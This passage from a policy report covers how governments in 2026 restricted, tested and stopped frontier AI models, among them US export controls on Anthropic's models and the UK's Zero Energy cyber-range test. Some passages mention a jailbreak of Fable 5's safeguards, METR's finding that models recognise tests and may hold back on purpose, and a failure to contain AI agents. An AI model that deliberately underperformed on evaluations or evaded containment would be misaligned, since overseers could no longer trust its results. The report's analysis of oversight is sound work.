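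Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. With published weights, a hospital can search its own systems for flaws without sending private data to a supplier or waiting for an AI company's approval. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Few criminals have a data centre, so the hardware requirement may delay misuse, though not by governments.

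### Stopping a model

To stop a model, an official needs evidence of danger, legal authority and a company that can carry out the order. A good order would restrict no more than the danger requires. The official might tell the company to block one kind of request, suspend some users or repair a safeguard before ordering it to withdraw the model completely.

The June restrictions were too broad in practice because they also cut off Americans, presumably including some who were using the models to fix software. An order that only bans sales would be too narrow, because the company's staff could go on using the model, which does little to reduce the risk that it escapes their control. As more firms build models into their daily work, suddenly withdrawing one could also cause accidents. An order should therefore specify what the developer has to do to get it lifted.

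### Incidents and repairs

When something goes wrong, the developer has to report it, somebody has to find the cause, and anyone exposed needs a warning. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law allows 72 hours for a report and California's allows 15 days, which is a long time if an agent is loose in another company's network. For models like Mythos Preview, the response also includes repairing flaws in other people's software, which can take far longer than testing the model.

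Suppose a model finds 2,000 serious flaws and maintainers can fix 50 a week. Fixing them all would take 40 weeks. During a 30-day government review, the length used in the United States, maintainers would fix about 214 flaws, or 11%. If the developer then releases the model to everyone, attackers can use it to look for the other 1,786.

A month may be enough to test the model, but it is far too short to fix the flaws the model finds. Restricted access would have to last more than nine months for maintainers to fix them all, and it helps only while attackers have nothing equally good. If downloadable models caught up in six months, as some people feared in April, maintainers would have fixed 1,300 flaws by then and 700 would remain, so it makes sense to fix the worst first. The software industry's usual practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery would also be a problem, because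 maintainers would have fixed only about 643 by then.

The repair rate changes the result a great deal:

| Flaws fixed per week | Time to fix all 2,000 | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 87 weeks | 99 |
| 50 | 40 weeks | 214 |
| 100 | 20 weeks | 429 |
| 467 | 30 days | 2,000 |
| 700 | 20 days | 2,000 |

The lowest and highest rates in the table are close to real ones. In May, Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's public count of flaws its models had found in open-source software, with 1,596 reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported and 629 patched. That is about 23 patches a week, while new reports arrived more than six times as fast. Reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

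Companies that fix their own code can be much quicker. Anthropic reported that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the software and the number of people differ. But they suggest that a month of restricted access could help a large software company a lot and a volunteer project very little.

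AI can help write patches, but writing them may not be the slowest step. Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick. AI-written patches also need checking. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research in which about half of them failed. If maintainers in the example doubled their output to 100 patches a week but half didn't work, they would still have only 50 working patches a week.

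Hurrying also has risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) suggests that a rush to patch may have contributed to a string of large outages in November, though the causes of most are disputed or unknown. Even after a patch exists, a flaw remains dangerous until users install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, leaving users less time to install the patch.

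Whoever decides how long access stays restricted therefore needs figures on repairs as well as tests of the model. Paying more people to assess reports might help more than extending a review by another month.

### Answering for decisions

The people who make these decisions have to explain them to a body that can correct them, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, so they need to keep a record of the evidence and their reasons. Appeals also have to be quick, because the process fails if a company wins its case only after the model is obsolete.

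Appeals also tend to be one-sided. A developer that officials refuse has a strong reason to appeal, but the people a wrongly approved model might harm usually don't know that officials made a decision. So a legislature or public auditor would have to review approvals as well as refusals. As long as developers make release decisions themselves, they too should have to answer to somebody outside the company.

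### How to judge an institution

These jobs suggest seven tests for any body that wants to do some of them.

| Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can it demand information, or delay or stop a model, without the developer's consent? |
| Technical skill | Can its staff test a model and understand the results? |
| Secure handling | Can it protect model weights, exploits and lists of unpatched flaws? |
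| Independence | Can it rule against a large developer, or against the government's wishes? |
| Speed | Can it act within days in an emergency? |
| Reach | Can it deal with biological misuse and loss of control as well as hacking? |
| Accountability | Must it give reasons, and can somebody overturn its decisions? |

Passing one of these tests may make it harder for an institution to pass another. Many of the people with the necessary skill work for developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI, and points to the American securities industry's self-regulatory body as a way to bring in industry expertise. But critics quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, fear that the industry would capture such a body. Government testers have a milder version of this problem if their access depends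 on companies' goodwill, since a company might not invite them back after a harsh report.

The more kinds of danger an institution covers, the harder it can be to keep it both skilled and secure. An institution that handles every danger needs virologists as well as hackers, and each extra specialist with access to dangerous material is another person who might leak it. Several specialised bodies could limit that risk, but then somebody has to notice any danger that none of them covers.

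Acting quickly makes it harder for officials to give reasons and hear objections. In an emergency, they could act first under an order that expires after a few weeks unless they justify it to a court. This wouldn't help much with published weights, because even a few hours may be too long to wait.

The hardest conflict is between secrecy and accountability. Nobody should publish a list of unpatched flaws, but outsiders need those details to judge whether a decision to withhold a model was right. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures while refusing to release details.

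Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing, for each secret finding, a hash, which is a short code calculated from the full description. Even a tiny change to the description produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the company hasn't altered the text. By early November, its list of hashes had 7,349 entries.

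Officials could do the same with their reasons for delaying a model. But a hash can't show what somebody left out or whether the decision was wise. An explanation next year also doesn't help a developer challenge a delay today, so a judge or a small group of legislators would need permission to read the secret evidence while the decision can still be changed.

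## Government testing before release

The US government uses a secret test to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. President Trump ordered officials to develop it in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain and Germany rely on research institutes that examine models and advise the government. None of these arrangements formally lets officials refuse a release, but American officials have had a good deal of influence over when models come out.

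### How the American review works

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models' cyber capabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, had 60 days to develop it. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision on this after consulting other officials.

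A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while the model is still in development. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" together. These organisations get the model before its wider release so that they can secure important systems.

The 30 days run before the trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't set how long their early access lasts, although most of the repair work would happen then. A full review followed by two months with partners would delay public release by about three months, but the developer and officials could instead agree to give partners two weeks.

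In April, Anthropic chose its own partners, and the White House could only object when the company wanted to add more. Under the order, officials help choose partners from the start. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, coordinates efforts to find flaws and distribute patches.

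Section 3 ends with a clause that it cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt pushed into a "voluntary" review could not sue for a breach of the clause.

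### Why 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. It cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want regulation to be a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

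The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The later version cut the limit to 30 days but otherwise hardly changed the text. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the dispute over timing but lost the larger one.

The shorter review may not have hurt defenders much, though critics could see it as a victory for industry over safety. The 90-day review would also have delayed the trusted partners' access to the model. Until they got it, software companies and hospitals would have depended on the government to find flaws and pass them on. A shorter review lets them start looking for flaws sooner. It also gives officials less time for testing, which matters if they have to design new tests for a new kind of model.

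Critics objected to the order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the open-ended order would give officials new ways to control AI, possibly including what models may say.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the Trump administration's AI framework was final, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of offensive cyber skills.

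The White House did not plan to show its AI model evaluation framework to anybody else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026, in Lawfare) lists some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

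There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and some tasks might help attackers. But these risks don't justify hiding the procedure. Officials could safely tell a developer's rivals, and the hospitals hoping for early access, how they choose trusted partners and how long a review may last.

The secrecy also matters for open models, whose weights the developer publishes. The order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open ones. Since nobody can recall published weights, the review and the partners' early access are the last chance to act. Companies that publish weights and the people who use their models therefore have the greatest need to know whether the framework treats open models differently.

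### Is it a licence in disguise?

Developers were already working with the government before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. According to the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, Anthropic said the same day that the Commerce Department had cleared it to give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had approved the release. Google said on 21 July that it had let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance.

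Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, calls the result a licensing system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may sell it to everyone. Conner admits that no single step creates a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models act as the threat behind the system, because every other developer saw what could happen.

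Conner worries most about abuse. A president could secretly count the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or officials could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival company that the president's family had invested in. Conner doesn't allege that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the rules are unpublished.

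The Center for American Progress leans left, but some on the right agree. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order as, in practice, an involuntary licensing regime. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within a few weeks the government had used the supposedly voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models.

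OpenAI's general release was delayed by 13 days. OpenAI said that the government influenced the launch, which is strong evidence that it did, but the evidence that OpenAI gave in to a threat is weaker. Companies often join voluntary schemes for their own reasons, according to an article on the order in Just Security. Stratfor reports that OpenAI called cooperation the best way to get to wider access, though it did not want such arrangements to become normal practice in the long run.

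Even so, "de facto licensing" seems a fair description of how things worked in June and July. A company refused a real licence can usually demand reasons and appeal, whereas the order provides for neither. But a developer that ignored a request would break no law, and the government would then have to decide whether to use export controls again and defend that decision in public.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful. It argues that the order rejects mandatory review but creates what such a review would need most, a government test for whether a model has become dangerous. A later Congress could attach legal duties to that test. Conner also wants Congress to act, by giving the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto.

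### Institutes that test by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot back its requests with a comparable threat. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It tests unreleased models only if their developers agree, and it cannot block a release. It does have a large technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to computing power.

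The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and in 2024 signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The center can't block a release either, and Section 3 of the June order does not mention it. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered. So on paper, the civilian body with experience testing frontier models has at most an advisory role in the government's main review of them.

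Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up a third such institute, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against the country's banks. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) wrote in September that the government had not yet made many of the decisions that will determine what the institute can do. For now it is a "virtual" institution in Berlin that draws on two existing authorities, the cybersecurity agency BSI and the Federal Network Agency. Its permanent legal form is undecided. Proposals for its budget mostly range from €60 million to €75 million a year.

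A German AI safety institute may have difficulty recruiting, because federally funded bodies in Germany generally can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the institute a government-owned company, like the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions. Parliament let that agency decide for itself when to pay more. The agency can also carry part of its budget into the next year, which would help an institute whose priorities may change within weeks.

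The German government has said that the institute will not be a regulator, and Pralle and colleagues welcome this. They worry that developers will hold back information if their secrets might reach an enforcement agency such as the Federal Network Agency, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act in Germany and can ask the European Commission to act against a developer. They therefore suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two authorities, without identifying a company.

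That would probably make it easier to get access to unreleased models. But if the institute found that one of them was far too dangerous to sell, it could warn ministers, while the officials with legal powers over the developer would learn only that some model had a problem. An institute with its own legal powers would avoid this problem, though developers might invite it to test fewer models. Even a purely scientific institute can't count on being invited, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's institute test it first.

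### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows what testing by invitation can achieve. It describes tests of two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The builders of the easier range that Claude Mythos Preview beat in April had left a way in for the model to find.

Zero Energy had no planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It imitates the network of a company that follows many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence. A model had to break in without human help, using a route that the builders had not intended. Constantin gives the results:

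| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

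GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is a small sample but convincing evidence that it usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur in at most about one in twenty such experiments. The sample is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs were on the same one.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public version. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice and remove an intruder within 15 hours. A setup error also gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

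Turning off the safeguards was still the right choice for measuring danger, because it shows roughly what someone could do with stolen weights or a complete jailbreak. Officials deciding on a public release would also need to know how well the safeguards work, which this test was not designed to measure. The missing defenders and the setup error are more serious limitations, because they could make the models look better at hacking than they are.

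Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra, finding that it could pose a real risk to many systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, because a well-defended company network can be easier to break into than a single piece of very well-protected software. A network contains many machines, accounts and settings, and an attacker may need only a few mistakes among them.

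The institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI, which itself rated the model "Critical" for cyber skills, launched it within about a week. The tests supported that rating, but the institute had no say in whether the rating should delay the launch. The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model became available to the public.

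The tests also show how quickly an evaluation can become too easy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A range that the best models always beat can still show whether a new model has reached their level, but not how far it has surpassed them. If a range takes five months to build and models beat it in its first week, testers have to start on the next one before they know what it should measure.

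### What these tests can miss

METR found that models increasingly recognise tests, and this affects some results more than others. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised that the network was a simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might have held back on purpose. Officials should therefore trust a cyber benchmark more as evidence that a model is dangerous than as evidence that it is safe.

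The American benchmark also measures only cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. This may matter little for general-purpose models, because many of their abilities tend to improve together, but it matters more for specialised ones. Pralle and colleagues give the example of models trained on genomes, which could help design dangerous pathogens. They think the German institute should examine such models too, although the decision to create it seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. The British institute already studies chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control.

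Testing can itself cause accidents. By late August the British institute had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in announcing a serious failure to contain AI agents, according to LawAI. In October CISA, the NSA and other agencies issued voluntary guidance on keeping models inside their test environments. The guidance also recommended independent testing, and Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject so far in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

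### Which jobs they do

The American review covers more of the seven jobs of oversight than the institutes do, but it does several of them only if the developer cooperates.

| Job | American review | Testing institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | Yes, by a classified threshold | They choose what to ask for, which binds nobody |
| Getting information | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent |
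| Testing | Cyber skills only | Yes, and in Britain other dangers too |
| Deciding on release and access | Officials help choose early users and have asked for delays | Advice only |
| Stopping a model | No | No |
| Handling incidents and repairs | Through the separate clearinghouse | Research and advice |
| Answering for decisions | No duty in the order to publish reasons, and no appeal | They make no binding decisions, but Britain publishes some results |

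People who never deal with the institutes can still use their results. A bank can read about Zero Energy and decide to monitor its network more closely, and a legislator can cite it in a debate. Only a small group can use the NSA's results this way, but those results reach officials who can directly ask a company to wait, and so far OpenAI, at least, has agreed.

If a developer doesn't agree to testing, Germany would have to rely on the EU's AI Office, and Britain's institute has no enforcement powers. The American order gives officials no powers against a company that refuses, so in June they turned to export controls, which were written for other purposes.

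## Using existing government powers to stop a model

A government without an AI licensing law can still control other things a developer does, such as serving foreign customers or selling to the military. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export powers to force Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch. This was the US government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

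### Three days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

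Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

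American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so Anthropic had to account for foreigners in the country, such as a Canadian student in Ohio, as well as users abroad. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including some of the people it needed to fix the problem.

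A developer that checked customers' passports at sign-up could obey a similar letter and keep its American service running. Export control would then be a poor way to deal with an American criminal, or with a model that was dangerous no matter who used it.

### What the letter was

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Officials usually have to publish a draft of a new export rule and invite comments, but with an is-informed letter they can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports, starting immediately. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

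The procedure is quick partly because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the Anthropic letter, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval for such a letter.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick said officials feared that those services would obtain the models. But his letter covered every foreigner in the world, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce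 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that reach "without precedent".

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

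The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers give away the technology, access to the model starts to resemble a transfer of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory at least plausible, since a model's answers could themselves include controlled information, such as how to build a cyberattack tool. But the restrictions in Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole rather than to particular answers.

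A software company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, and the department lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit. A developer losing sales of its best model every day has good reason to settle, so an order can work even if its legality is doubtful.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

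Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which were minor and already known. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

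Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but its claim about other models is fairly easy to check because customers can use those models too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported the company. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so on the public evidence the jailbreak looks like a weak reason to withdraw a model from so many people. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would prevent them all from releasing models, since no company knows how to prevent every jailbreak.

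Officials may have known less that Friday afternoon than everyone did two weeks later. If the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, attackers might have done serious damage over a weekend. That risk would have justified a short emergency halt, but it is harder to see why Fable had to stay offline until July.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". This arrangement favoured the more dangerous version, because approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards,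 while the public still had no access to Fable.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary customers' harmless programming work more often.

Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The arrangement looks a lot like a licence with conditions, but officials negotiated it privately with one company,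 and its competitors had no such conditions in writing.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

The government had already tried a different power against Anthropic, in a dispute unrelated to hacking. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, for which it thought the technology was too unreliable. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave the company three days to agree, but it refused.

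Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote the laws behind this label so that the Pentagon could keep out suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage its systems. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

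The government based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a four-page memo as the government's entire justification. The government first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into military systems, but it later abandoned that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and it based this largely on the company's public criticism. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

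Four weeks later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. Its case concerned the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a security risk in Pentagon systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also held that Hegseth had acted constitutionally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges also disagreed about whether the government had treated the company unconstitutionally.

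On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

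The supply chain risk designation is nearly useless for overseeing dangerous models. It can cost a developer a lot of money, but the public can still use the model. The government's own lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation matters to oversight mainly as a threat, since a developer with large government contracts might change its safety rules to avoid being designated.

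### Emergency laws

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could make companies prioritize orders the military needed. He proposed to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Lin noted that this was contradictory, because within days the same officials called the company a danger to national security.

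The Defense Production Act lets the government make a company supply something, so it is badly suited to stopping a model's release. Of existing US laws, it may come closest to giving the government the power to make a developer share a model with officials, though Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it. President Biden used the act more mildly in 2023, as the legal basis for requiring reports on AI training.

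The president also has emergency economic powers, which the Treasury uses to impose sanctions on foreign governments and companies. These powers cover some services that export rules may not, and American sanctions on Russia already apply to certain cloud services. But the law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review calls these powers an even weaker basis for the June order than export control.

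| Power | Original purpose | Use against Anthropic | Effect on a public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals | Licence requirement for foreign access to two models | Ends foreign access, and all access if the developer can't check nationality |
| Supply-chain designation | Keep spies and saboteurs out of government systems | Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems | None directly |
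| Defense Production Act | Secure goods the military needs | A threat in February | None, since it compels supply |
| Emergency economic powers | Put pressure on foreign adversaries | None | Uncertain |

### Should officials have such powers?

The first argument for the government's use of export control is that it was fast. Officials could act on the day they decided there was a danger, and a large company obeyed within hours. Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and a foreign spy agency or criminal group would not have waited for one. Kessler told Congress that the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risks and not only a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. News reports had suggested that the call alone prompted it.

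Supporters of the Pentagon make a related argument about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But Thayer thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of vital AI keeps control over its lawful uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker reason to label the first one a security threat.

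The biggest problem with the export letter is the lack of published standards for how serious a jailbreak must be before officials withdraw a model. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills. If so, either Fable was worse than it looked or the identity of its developer mattered. Hegseth's reaction points to the second explanation, because he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Chris McGuire, interviewed by Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, suspected that "deep personal animosity" was involved and that OpenAI or Google might never have received such a letter.

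Going to court is too slow to correct a mistake. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation on 9 March, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. By the time it ruled on the challenge itself, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed.

Allies had no say in the shutdown, even though they lost access to tools for protecting their own networks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told other G7 leaders that it was a warning about relying too heavily on American technology. McGuire pointed out that Canadians couldn't use Fable while loopholes still let China get the chips needed to build such models. Export letters do little to stop a Chinese developer, so a country that uses them mainly against its own companies could push customers towards models it can't control.

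Dean Ball anticipated part of this problem in May, when he and the hosts of the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release. The June letter is consistent with this, because it applied to a model already on sale, covered only foreigners, and gave officials no general right to inspect or approve models.

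Kessler more or less confirmed Adam Conner's view that the June restrictions act as a threat behind the voluntary review. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they ignored that process. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican, Keith Self, also questioned the bureau's approach, and Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Some members of Congress have since proposed a statutory power, including in July's AI Kill Switch Act.

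## Laws on developers in the European Union and California

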